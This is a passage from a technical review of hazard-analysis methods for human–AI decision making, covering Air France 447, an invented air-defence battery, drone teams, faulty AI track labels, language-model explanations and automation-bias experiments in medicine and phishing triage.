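In their usual mode, which Airbus calls normal law, an A330's computers stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft. When the computers lose reliable airspeed data, they switch to alternate law, which does not give this protection. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447* points out that airlines taught pilots that the aircraft could not stall in normal law, and that pilots spent all their flying time in that mode. It is understandable that after the switch they would still believe the aircraft could not stall. A pilot with that belief about the aircraft's state and behaviour could consider a nose-up command safe and a stall warning false.

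The crew also had little information to correct the belief. The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, as Human Factors 101 notes, and the airspeed instruments had failed. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel the other making the opposite input. The stall warning was also misleading, because for a time the wrong action silenced it and correctly lowering the nose set it off again. When the measured airspeed became too low, the computers rejected the data, and the warning stopped until the readings became valid again.

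Even a pilot who had worked all this out would have had to choose a drastic action, a 35-degree dive according to an article in the magazine Flying. The article also quotes the French investigators, who concluded that the design of the warning, combined with the way airline pilots train for stalls, did not produce the expected behaviour reliably enough.

Other accounts put more weight on the crew. NASA Safety Center's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012) says the immediate causes included the crew failing to recognise the unreliable airspeed and the stall, and being unable to apply the right controls. It treats aircraft design and training as underlying issues. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016) argues that it is inappropriate to focus on what the crew were unaware of, and tries to explain the whole system of people and equipment instead. The second approach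 seems more useful to somebody redesigning the cockpit, who can fix a specific defect, such as a warning that stops during a deep stall, but can't tell what to change from a finding that the crew "failed to identify the stall".

The case is weaker as evidence that the extension works, because France and Thomas knew how the flight had ended and therefore which beliefs to look for. Investigators can only infer what the pilots thought from recordings of their voices and inputs. The demonstration shows that the questions can be used to organise an account of a complicated accident. Showing that analysts would have found the same scenario before 2009 would require testing the method with people who had never heard of the crash.

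### Three scenarios for the officer

The air-defence battery has not had an accident, so its analyst has to imagine what beliefs could lead the officer to an unsafe decision. The scenarios below reuse the earlier invented numbers. Each explains a different row of the officer's table and starts from a different part of the extension.

*A wrong belief about the environment (U-2, wrong target).* Air traffic control moves the air route at noon, but the battery's map still shows the old one. An airliner on the new route therefore appears on the screen well away from any route, heading for the port. The aid takes its route data from the same map and marks the track "hostile, 87%". The officer checks the mark against the map, finds that they agree because both use the outdated route, and authorises the engagement. A call to air traffic control would reveal the mistake, but the officer sees no reason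 to make one. If the map showed that its route data were six hours old, the officer would at least know that the route might have changed.

A wrong belief about how the system behaves can lead an officer to leave an authorisation open too long (U-8). Suppose a hostile aircraft turns away after the first missile misses. The officer believes that the authorisation closes automatically when a target retreats, and moves on to another track. The authorisation stays open, so when the aircraft enters the air route, the battery fires again, with an airliner close to the missile's path. The officer's belief came from a training simulator that ran an older version of the software, in which authorisations did close automatically. The screen then reinforced it, because the symbol of a retreating track fades in the same way as that of a cancelled one.

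An officer can hold correct beliefs and still make an unsafe choice, as in U-5 (no time to answer the radio). Three unidentified aircraft approach together, and the officer has time to check only two of them properly. The officer calls the nearest aircraft by radio and authorises the engagement immediately, planning to cancel if its pilot answers during the missile's 30-second flight. The pilot answers after 20 seconds, but by then the officer is on the telephone about the second aircraft and does not hear. The officer knows that the aircraft is unidentified, how long a check would take and how the "cancel" command works. Under time pressure, firing first and checking later seems to protect both the port and the aircraft.

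A more accurate aid would not prevent the second scenario and might not prevent the third. It would prevent the first only if somebody also gave it a current map. An analyst who had started with the aid's error rate would probably have found one of the three scenarios.

All three are guesses about what officers think. An interviewer could test the second by asking officers, without warning, what happens to an open authorisation when the target turns back. For the third, a simulator could show whether anyone fires first and checks later. Engineers with little training in human factors may also miss beliefs that a psychologist would suspect at once. France presents the model partly as a framework for engineers and psychologists to talk to each other, which may be as valuable as the questions.

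### When members share or exchange control

So far, this section has considered only one person deciding. In many teams, two members can give the same command, or one hands control to another mid-task. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous ships, which people supervise from the shore and sometimes take over. It found that unsafe human control actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Monkhouse's thesis develops a separate hazard analysis method for cars in which the driver and the automation share control. Monkhouse tried the method alone on three levels of automation, and on a fourth, a highly automated vehicle, with the company developing it.

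*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to such teams in a method called STPA-Teaming. The method builds on work by Kopeikin and colleagues, who compared human teams and machines and identified nine kinds of collaborative interaction. To illustrate each kind, suppose the battery gets a second officer during large attacks and both officers can authorise engagements.

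| Kind of interaction | What it could look like at the battery |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Both officers need the same picture of which tracks are hostile |
| Lateral coordination | The officers agree who takes which track, and neither can give the other orders |
| Mutually closing control loops | One officer authorises an engagement and the other watches the result and reports it |
| Shared authority | Either officer can authorise an engagement of the same track |
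| Transfer of authority | One officer hands a sector to the other |
| Dynamic authority | The commands open to each officer change as the attack develops |
| Dynamic hierarchy | One officer becomes the other's superior when the attack begins |
| Dynamic membership | A second battery joins the defence |
| Dynamic connectivity | Jamming cuts the link between the officers for a few minutes |

The first added step is to put these interactions into the control structure, so that each controller's process model covers its teammates as well as the process it controls. For example, an officer's process model could be wrong about what the other officer is doing even if it is right about every aircraft.

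The second added step is to look for unsafe combinations of control actions. Ordinary STPA examines one controller's command at a time, which is not enough when two people can give the same command. If the first officer does not authorise engaging an attacker, the port may still be safe because the second officer has done so, so the analysis must consider their actions together. Two officers who can each give or withhold two commands produce 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Suppose the commands are to engage track 1 and to engage track 2, and both tracks are hostile. If neither officer engages either track, both attackers get through. If both officers engage track 1 and neither engages track 2, the battery wastes a missile and one attacker gets through, even though each officer chose a real target.

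Kopeikin and colleagues treat timing separately. The analyst takes one command from each of two controllers and compares when the commands start and end, which gives eight possible orderings. If the first officer in a handover stops covering a sector before the second begins, the sector is briefly undefended. If the second officer starts too early, both are in charge at once. The procedure looks for such gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The number of combinations grows very fast. Three controllers with four commands each have 2¹², or 4,096, without counting timing. Kopeikin therefore wrote an algorithm that groups the combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

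In the third added step, the analyst explains how an unsafe combination could arise. The analyst first considers how control inside the team could produce it, then looks for causes within each controller, then in the nine kinds of interaction, and finally among the other causes that standard STPA covers, such as faulty feedback. In the example of the two officers who both engaged track 1, the first officer may have announced the choice over a link that was down. The second officer would then have heard nothing and assumed that track 1 was free.

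Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but some of the gain could have come from analyzing the same system a second time. The evidence would be stronger if two similar groups of analysts had worked on the system for the same number of hours, one with the added steps and one without.

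Whether a project needs the extra work also depends on how much its machines collaborate. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those in use, although they warn that the sample does not represent all systems. The battery with one officer and an aid that cannot fire would gain little from counting combinations. The mass-attack mode is different because switching to it transfers authority from the officer to the aid, and the officer may miss the switch.

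### A drone course in Norway

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, analysed a team that had actually flown. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs a five-day course for operators of the Valkyrie drone system. Trainees spend a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. A mission operator gives the drones their tasks, and a vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. The trainees swap roles and manage up to three drones.

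Stensrud and colleagues used STPA-Coordination, another extension of STPA. The analyst follows the usual four steps but looks for unsafe control actions under nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Kopeikin's nine kinds of interaction describe ways controllers can work together, whereas these elements are things a team needs to coordinate at all. The researchers drew on voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions from 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one short, and the other went ahead in poor visibility under low cloud.

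The operators in both sessions followed the syllabus and guidelines, yet coordination still broke down. When they swapped roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, and tasks started late. Spoken alerts such as "new detection" were useful one at a time but overwhelmed operators with several drones in the air, who missed cues or reacted late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task.

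France and Thomas's categories fit that last finding well. The machine behaved as designed, but the operators lacked a reliable belief about how it would behave, so more reliable fallback software would not have solved the problem. Stensrud and colleagues recommend an interface that clearly shows the status of each task and the authority behind each command, filters for the alerts, and training against opponents who react.

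The paper claims that the resulting constraints directly improved predictability and clarity about authority, which goes beyond its evidence because it reports no measurements from before and after the changes. It also claims that the method is complete in a way ad hoc analysis cannot be, but it does not compare the two. It does show that real operators run into the kinds of coordination problem the method is meant to find, though on a small system and with instructors watching.

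They are also cautious about simulators. A simulator lacks some of the social stress, bad weather and time pressure of a real flight, so a team that coordinates well in one may not do so in the air. Simulator tests of the officer's three scenarios would have the same limitation, especially for the scenario that depends on time pressure.

### Reusing hazards that others have found

All these methods start from scratch and take a lot of work. Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) tried to do part of that work once for the whole field of small drones that fly largely by themselves while a person supervises and can step in. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, they collected hazards from the literature and arranged them in hazard trees that other projects can reuse.

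The trees start from system hazards and lead to human interaction points, where a person and the drone affect each other. The researchers also identified the mission modes and the hazard factors, meaning the conditions that make an interaction dangerous, together with possible mitigations. In an invented example, the hazard is that a drone hits a tree during a search, and the interaction point is when the operator takes manual control. One hazard factor is that the operator does not know the drone's height, and a mitigation is to show the height next to the manual control button. A project team can follow the branches and decide which apply to its own drone.

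Vierhauser and colleagues checked how well the trees covered recent drone incidents from the media and regulators, and had six experts use the trees to identify hazards for particular missions. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses effectively and helped people think about safety. However, incident reports contain only events that somebody noticed and reported, and a tree that covers past incidents may still miss future ones. Six experts can show that the trees are usable, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how many hazards a typical team would overlook.

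Testing can find some hazards that nobody has put in a tree. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a system large numbers of unusual or wrong inputs to see what breaks. In *HIFuzz*, the inputs are human mistakes. Simulated people make them first, which is inexpensive and endangers nobody. Real people then replace the simulated ones, and the last tests take place in the real world. Chambers and colleagues applied the method to a system of several autonomous drones and found that each stage served a distinct purpose in revealing weaknesses. The method can reveal a dangerous combination of mistakes that no analyst had imagined, but it does not explain why a person would make them, so the analyst still needs a scenario.

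A reusable tree is probably enough when a new project changes the equipment but not what the person does. A rescue team that buys a drone with a better camera, and supervises it through a similar screen on similar missions, can start from the tree and check each branch. The parking study gives a rough idea of the risk when the person's role changes. Each added stage of automation left 30 to 35 of the driver's unsafe actions unchanged and introduced 6 to 12 new ones. A tree built for one stage would therefore have missed about 15 to 27 percent of the unsafe actions at the next. The missed actions would have been those the new design introduced, which its engineers have had the least chance to learn about from experience.

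Comparing the old and new control structures is a reasonable way to decide what needs new analysis. New analysis is needed if a command moves from the person to the machine, the screen shows a new kind of information, a second person gets the same authority, or there is a loss that the earlier project did not consider. It can often be limited to those parts. If the battery replaces its radar with one that supplies the same data at the same speed, the existing scenarios need only a review. If it adds the mass-attack mode, the officer's main command changes from "authorise" to "veto", and the trees for the old mode will not include an officer who stays silent because they think silence means "do not fire".

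## Listing the ways AI-supplied information can be faulty

Only the first of the officer's three scenarios began with wrong data, and to find it the analyst had to think of a very specific event, an air route that moved at noon. In a more systematic search, the analyst takes each arrow in the control structure that carries information from a machine to a person and lists the ways that information could be faulty. The battery's officer receives at least five such flows of information: the aid's mark, its confidence, the track's number and position, the map, and the fire-control computer's report on a missile in flight.

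### Where two decision loops meet

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, sets out a five-step method for this search. The method assumes that the person and the machine each repeat a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what they observe), deciding and acting. LaMonica and colleagues drew such loops in pairs in 2022, and the newer method adds a way to find what can go wrong where the loops meet.

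1. Draw the task as an activity diagram, with a separate lane for each member of the team and that member's loop inside it.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to another. Each of these interaction points ends at the receiver's "observe" step.
3. Check each interaction point against a list of general failure modes.
4. Rewrite the failures that apply in the terms of the actual task.
5. Trace each one upstream to its causes and downstream to its effects.

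In the battery, the aid observes the radar data, compares them with its map, decides on a mark and displays it. The officer observes the mark and starts a much slower loop. If the aid revises its marks every second and a proper check takes the officer 25 seconds, the mark could change 25 times before the officer finishes checking the first one.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of prompts, which they call lenses. One concerns the person's intentions: whether they use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or don't use it at all. The other is a set of six questions about the machine's output. The examples in the table are invented for the battery.

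| Property | Question | Example that could mislead the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a given kind of input? | The aid is right about 99% of all tracks but wrong about half of those it marks hostile |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the airliners it marks hostile are propeller aircraft, which were rare in its training data |
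| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | The same radar report arrives twice and raises the confidence twice |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input change the output? | An aircraft speeds up slightly and its mark jumps from "unknown" to "hostile" |
| Uncertainty | How does the system treat doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | Jamming makes the radar data unreliable, but the screen still shows 87% |
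| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near and just beyond the limits of the design? | The aid has no training data on seaplanes and marks one "hostile, 95%" |

The accuracy example is easy to produce, though it may look contradictory. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the aid marks 9 of them as hostile, along with 10 of the 990 harmless ones. It is right about 989 tracks, so its accuracy is 98.9%. Its recall, the share of hostile tracks that it finds, is 90%. But its precision, the share of its hostile marks that are correct, is only 47% (9 of 19). An officer who knows only that the aid is "99% accurate" could easily take a hostile mark as nearly certain.

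The variability example relies on Larwood and colleagues' point that repeating an input to a Bayesian system, which updates a probability as evidence arrives, may increase that input's influence. Suppose the aid starts at even odds that an aircraft is hostile, then receives a radar report that is three times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If a second data link delivers the same report and the aid treats it as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. The officer sees much more confidence even though the repeated report added no new information about the aircraft.

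### One unreadable recommendation, two reactions

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate their method on the invented air traffic control aid that recommends a landing order. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In their example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, and the AI and the controller each work out where it could fit into the order.

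At one interaction point, the controller observes the recommended order. The paper lists three specialised failures there: the order keeps changing, the controller can't understand it, or understanding it takes too much thought. The first is a stability problem. The other two fall under a general failure, "not understandable in a timely manner", that none of the six questions covers. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and suggest adding a lens for time.

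They then trace the incomprehensible order back to two possible causes and forward to the controller's decision about whether to use it. Data near the edge of the system's operating range may have made it perform worse (robustness), or small changes in the input may have kept rearranging the order (stability). The controller may start ignoring the aid after repeatedly receiving unreadable recommendations (disuse), or may accept the order without understanding it (misuse).

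These reactions need different remedies, since telling controllers to trust the aid more might reduce disuse but would make misuse worse. At the battery, the same cluttered screen could lead to either reaction. One officer might ignore a correct "hostile" mark and fail to stop an attacker (U-1), while another might accept a wrong one and authorise fire at an airliner (U-2). The air traffic example is a thought exercise without real controllers, so it can't show which reaction is more common.

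Failures can also grow or shrink as they move downstream. Larwood and colleagues note that one unstable system feeding another may amplify the instability, while a system that ignores small fluctuations can absorb it. They give no fixed procedure for tracing these effects because the tracing depends heavily on the system.

### Guide words for a track label

The six questions don't cover late or missing information, which HAZOP's guide words address, so the two approaches are useful together. According to the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, HAZOP and STPA are the most common hazard analysis techniques for autonomous driving.

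Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, also applied HAZOP to a prototype AI aid for control towers at single-runway airports. The aid works out the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and shows each aircraft's place as a number on its electronic strip. Before the analysis, the team drew a timeline of the controller's thinking and actions alongside the AI's processing and actions. They also analysed the prototype with SHELL, a method that examines procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

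The findings Kirwan and colleagues describe come from SHELL, but HAZOP guide words would fit them well. In one scenario, the connection between the AI and the screen fails, so the controller keeps seeing an old landing order ("no" update). In another, a flying school's aircraft arrive unannounced and appear on the radar but not in the AI's sequence ("part of" the traffic). Kirwan and colleagues report that each analysis typically took one to five days plus some preparation, which is little effort compared with redesigning a finished tower. A later review of a different prototype, which helps pilots startled by a sudden event, raised 27 issues for its designers. Kirwan reports in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) that one resulting refinement was to use HAZOP to look for failure modes and ways to recover from them.

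A guide word describes a deviation, so the analyst has to decide what the information deviates from. In a chemical plant, this is normally the design intent. *EHAZOP* (2024), a version for assistive robots, uses the user's expectations instead. For example, the analyst considers what would happen if a function came earlier than the user expects or had the opposite effect. Both comparisons are useful for the battery. A screen that refreshes a mark only when the officer selects the track again may work as its designers intended, but it will mislead an officer who expects marks to refresh by themselves.

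Teams can also add their own guide words. In slides for HSE, Colin Chambers (2025) applies "misinterpretation" to a driverless factory vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space because of glare or sensor calibration drift.

The next table applies guide words to the battery's track label, which consists of the mark and its confidence. The label is meant to show a correct mark with a realistic confidence within 20 seconds, and to change when the evidence does. "Unsteady" is an extra guide word that covers stability.

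| Guide word | Faulty label | Possible cause | Possible unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An attacker has no label | The link between the aid and the screen is down | U-1: no engagement |
| More | The confidence is too high | The aid counts one radar report twice | U-2: wrong target |
| Less | The confidence is too low for a real attacker | The training data contain few aircraft of this type | U-6: engagement too late |
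| As well as | One attacker appears as two hostile tracks | The radar software splits one echo into two | Not in the officer's table |
| Part of | The mark appears without its confidence or age | The screen hides details to save space | U-2: wrong target |
| Reverse | An airliner has a "hostile" mark | The map shows an old air route | U-2: wrong target |
| Reverse | An attacker has a "friendly" mark | The attacker transmits a copied identification code | U-1: no engagement |
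| Other than | The label belongs to a different aircraft | The radar software reassigns a track number | U-2: wrong target |
| Early | The mark appears before there is enough evidence | The designers set no minimum for the evidence | U-5: no time to answer the radio |
| Late | The first mark takes 50 seconds | Too many tracks overload the aid | U-6: engagement too late |
| Late | A "hostile" mark stays after the aircraft has identified itself | The screen refreshes only when the officer selects the track | U-2: wrong target |
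| Unsteady | The mark keeps switching between "unknown" and "hostile" | The probability hovers around the threshold | U-6: engagement too late |

The search for faulty information can improve an earlier step of the analysis. For example, the "as well as" row reveals an unsafe decision that is missing from the nine entries in the officer's table. The officer may engage the same attacker twice under two track numbers and so waste a missile the battery needs (H-3). The analyst should add this decision as U-10.

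The 50-second delay would also reduce the number of attackers needed to create a hazard from three to two. The officer normally has 60 seconds, enough for two 25-second checks, but the extra 30 seconds for the mark leave only 30, enough for one.

### When everything works as built

Some causes in the table, such as the broken link, are malfunctions, in which a part stops working as built. Others are insufficiencies, in which every part works as built but the output is still wrong. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, explains how ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated road vehicles, treats insufficiencies. Under the standard, a functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification or a limit on the system's performance. It contributes to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it.

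In one example, a vehicle does not perceive lanes well enough. Snow, the triggering condition, covers a kerb, and the vehicle drives over the kerb towards people at a bus stop. The railway software that missed a child's hand had a similar problem, but the gap was in the specification.

A malfunction or either kind of insufficiency could make the battery's aid mark an airliner as hostile. A damaged memory chip might corrupt the airliner's altitude data, which would be a malfunction. Heavy rain might blur the radar data until the aid could no longer tell an airliner from a bomber, which would be a performance insufficiency. Or the designers may never have required the aid to use the current air route, which would be an insufficiency of specification.

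A self-test could detect the damaged chip, but it would report nothing wrong in the other two cases. A second copy of the aid wouldn't help in those cases either, because it would receive the same blurred data or use the same old map. Engineers who rely on spare parts and fault alarms could therefore protect the officer against malfunctions but not against insufficiencies.

The standard's model traces how an insufficiency and a trigger lead to hazardous behaviour by a vehicle. Applying it to a decision aid requires one more step. The battery's aid can't fire by itself in normal mode, so the analyst also has to explain why the officer would believe the wrong mark.

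### Following bad data to its source

After recognising an insufficiency, the analyst still has to find its source. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). PHASE extends the analysis to the people who collect the data and build the model. They developed it from three cases: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

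In the sepsis case, a warning could contribute to a clinician's misdiagnosis in several ways. The training data might lack information about the setting because the data team and the model team gave each other no feedback. The model might have learned poorly from good data. The warning might also be reasonable but misunderstood by the clinician. These causes can combine. An audit of the model alone would miss a clinician who trusted an imperfect warning too much or misread it.

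The same tracing explains why the battery's map was old. Nobody replaced that morning's file because air traffic control announces changes by telephone and no one at the battery has the job of entering them.

Rismani and colleagues found that the main concepts and steps of STPA carried over to AI with some adaptations. One adaptation is to recognise that an aid's role can depend on an organisation's rules. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis warning, the warning system in effect controls them, even though its designers call it decision support. A battery commander who ordered officers to follow every "hostile" mark would give the aid the same control over them without changing any software.

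Another adaptation covers systems that change. Retraining, an update or a new use can make safeguards designed for the earlier version inadequate. For example, a retrained aid might recognise drones better but become less reliable about helicopters, while officers still rely on what they learned from the old one. Rismani and colleagues argue that traditional STPA doesn't typically consider such scenarios. This is plausible, but they did not compare PHASE with ordinary STPA on the same system. They also acknowledge that three cases can't represent all AI and that the results depend on the analyst's choices.

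### Studies of air and missile defence aids

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), from the Naval Postgraduate School, is the closest published work to the battery. It divides an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target is destroyed, and lists 30 safety concerns. Several involve information that an officer would act on, including a friendly aircraft that looks like a threat, a recommendation that arrives late and a course of action that has gone out of date.

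They also list a miss that the system records as a kill. This would explain why the battery's officer might cancel an authorisation while the attacker is still coming (U-9). The fire-control computer, not the aid, would produce the false report, so an analyst who applied guide words only to the track label would not find it.

One of the three invented scenarios shows how training data can become misleading. A destroyer's AI has observed many drone swarms that all appeared to be doing harmless surveillance. When a smaller swarm approaches, the AI does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. An enemy could cause this deliberately by sending harmless swarms until the AI learns to treat them as normal.

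In another scenario, two AI aids at different levels of command give conflicting recommendations about whether to deal with bombers or cruise missiles first. Each recommendation could look sensible by itself, so an analyst who examines one arrow at a time might never notice the conflict. It helps to also check what else the officer sees at the same moment.

Across the scenarios, Cruz and colleagues most often found operational failures and errors in the AI's programming. Problems between people and machines were also significant, while attacks accounted for only a few failure modes. These results come from five master's students working through their own scenarios, so they are useful as a checklist but are weak evidence of how often each failure would occur.

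Their study was part of a larger research project at the school, which Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) summarize in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*. They give three reasons why AI brings new risks to weapons engagement decisions: AI systems adapt and can behave unexpectedly, they depend on representative and uncorrupted data, and people need an appropriate level of trust in them. The researchers warn that the root causes of failures may be difficult to detect, predict and prevent. If they are right, an analyst should expect even a careful table of faulty labels to have gaps.

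### When a language model writes the explanation

Suppose the battery adds a language model, so that the officer receives a sentence or two explaining each mark as well as the short label. Kirwan notes in a 2025 review that these models generally work by predicting the next word. They can respond to any query, but the response may be wrong, and some errors are plausible inventions known as hallucinations. Kirwan adds that an advanced model can make users feel they are dealing with a person, which can matter in a safety-critical setting.

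The review describes these problems but does not measure them, and language models have improved a great deal since its publication. A lower error rate does not remove the hazard, however, because an officer who has read hundreds of correct explanations has less reason to check the next one.

The model can write a false statement fluently. For example, it writes "Track 4127 has ignored two radio calls" when nobody has called the aircraft. The officer cannot tell from the wording that the statement is false, and no longer has a reason to make the call that would reveal the mistake. This could lead directly to U-5, an engagement before the aircraft has had time to answer.

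AI-supplied information can also omit doubt. The radar log records a "possible match, weak signal", but the model writes that the aircraft "matches a known bomber". This leaves out "possible" and "weak", which would have made the officer cautious. The guide word for this fault is "part of", and its effect is the same as "more" confidence.

Output can also vary because, as Larwood and colleagues point out, generative models are designed to randomise it. Two officers who ask about the same track could therefore receive explanations with different emphasis, and only one explanation might mention the weak signal.

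An analyst can check such explanations by splitting each one into claims and matching every claim to a record in the radar, radio or map data. A claim with no matching record may be invented. The analyst also has to search the records for anything the model left out, such as a weak signal, because checking the claims alone will not reveal omissions.

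## Estimating how often faulty information becomes a wrong decision

The battery's tables list a dozen ways a track label can be faulty and the unsafe decisions that could follow, but they don't show how often faulty labels would lead to those decisions. A project that can afford only one improvement, either a better model or a better way for the officer to check labels, needs at least a rough estimate of how much each would help.

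### Nine wrong engagements in a thousand

Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *a* the chance that the person then acts on the wrong information, and *h* the chance that the person decides wrongly although the AI is right. Then:

P(wrong) = e·a + (1 − e)·h

The first term covers wrong decisions that follow wrong information, and the second covers those that people make despite correct information.

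This example uses new, invented figures for 1,000 tracks that are not hostile. The aid marks 2% of them hostile (*e*). The officer authorises engagement of 40% of the mislabelled tracks (*a*) and 0.1% of the correctly labelled ones (*h*). Without the aid, the same officer would wrongly engage 15 of the 1,000.

| Tracks | Number | Wrong engagements without the aid | Wrong engagements with the aid |
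|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the wrong label | 20 | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) |
| Aid gives the right label | 980 | 10 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| All | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 9 (0.9%) |

The aid prevents nine wrong engagements and adds three, so it is an improvement overall. Eight of the nine wrong engagements that still occur follow a wrong label, and how to divide those eight between the officer and the aid is a separate question.

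Multiplying the aid's and the officer's error rates is misleading here, as it was for the railway guard, because their errors are not independent. The aid is wrong on 2% of tracks and the unaided officer on 1.5%, so multiplying gives 0.03%, or 0.3 wrong engagements in 1,000 tracks. The table has 8. Tracks that the aid misclassifies, such as an airliner that has left its route with a broken transponder, also tend to be hard for the officer. This raises the figure from 0.3 to 5. The "hostile" label then influences the officer's judgement, which raises the figure from 5 to 8. An analyst who tested officers only on ordinary tracks would miss the first effect, which is the larger one here.

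The formula also gives a first comparison of possible improvements. Halving *e* to 1% leaves about 5 wrong engagements. Lowering *a* to 25%, the officer's unaided error rate on the same tracks, leaves about 6. Even a perfect *h* would prevent only one wrong engagement.

However, a change in *e* can also change *a*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If halving the aid's errors made officers so trusting that *a* doubled to 80%, the battery would again make nine wrong engagements. The project therefore has to measure *a* again after improving the model.

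Missed attackers need a separate calculation because an aid that marks 2% of harmless tracks as hostile might mark 10% of hostile tracks as harmless, and an officer may check an alarm more carefully than an all-clear. The two results shouldn't be added together, because one concerns fire at harmless aircraft (H-1) and the other concerns an attack on the port (H-2).

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

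To estimate *a*, researchers need cases with known answers and people who decide both with and without the aid. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students judged from 21 photographs whether children's eardrums were normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind them. They judged each photograph first unaided, then with probability scores that appeared to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores so that they pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3. With the scores, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs and fell from 41% to 25% on the other 3.

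Participants received wrong advice 777 times and gave a wrong final answer 585 times, so *a* was 75%. In 411 of those cases, they had already been wrong before they saw the advice. In the other 174, they changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is 54% of the 322 cases in which they had been right before seeing wrong advice. Researchers could reasonably report either percentage as "automation bias". The value for the formula is 75%, but the unaided error rate on the same photographs was 59%, which shows how much of the 75% would have occurred without the advice.

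These results fit the formula well. The AI was wrong on 14% of photographs, *a* was 75% and *h* was 17%, so the formula gives 25% wrong answers overall, which matches the 75% accuracy that Hedman and colleagues reported. The estimate of *a* is less certain than it may seem from the number of participants, because it depends on only three photographs. Everyone also saw the photographs without AI first, so some changes in their answers could come from a second look.

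*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. One worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and explanations, and one received the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

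When the agent wrongly cleared a dangerous email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, they also flagged it 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Analysts may have trusted the agent more when it cleared an email because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct but only 80% of its "malicious" ones.

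Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and the product closes these automatically. This may be a sensible use of analysts' time, but analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the threats it had cleared, and without human review they would catch none. The equivalent at the battery would be to remove every track marked "friendly" from the officer's screen.

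The reversed verdicts can show how advice influences people, but they contain almost no shared difficulty. Analysts working alone missed 17% of the threats with reversed verdicts and 18% of the others, so the two sets were about equally hard. An experiment with a real model does include shared difficulty, but people's overall accuracy is not enough to work out *a*. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI model, at least four weeks apart. The model raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The second figure combines readings in which the model was right with readings in which it was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists followed a wrong answer.

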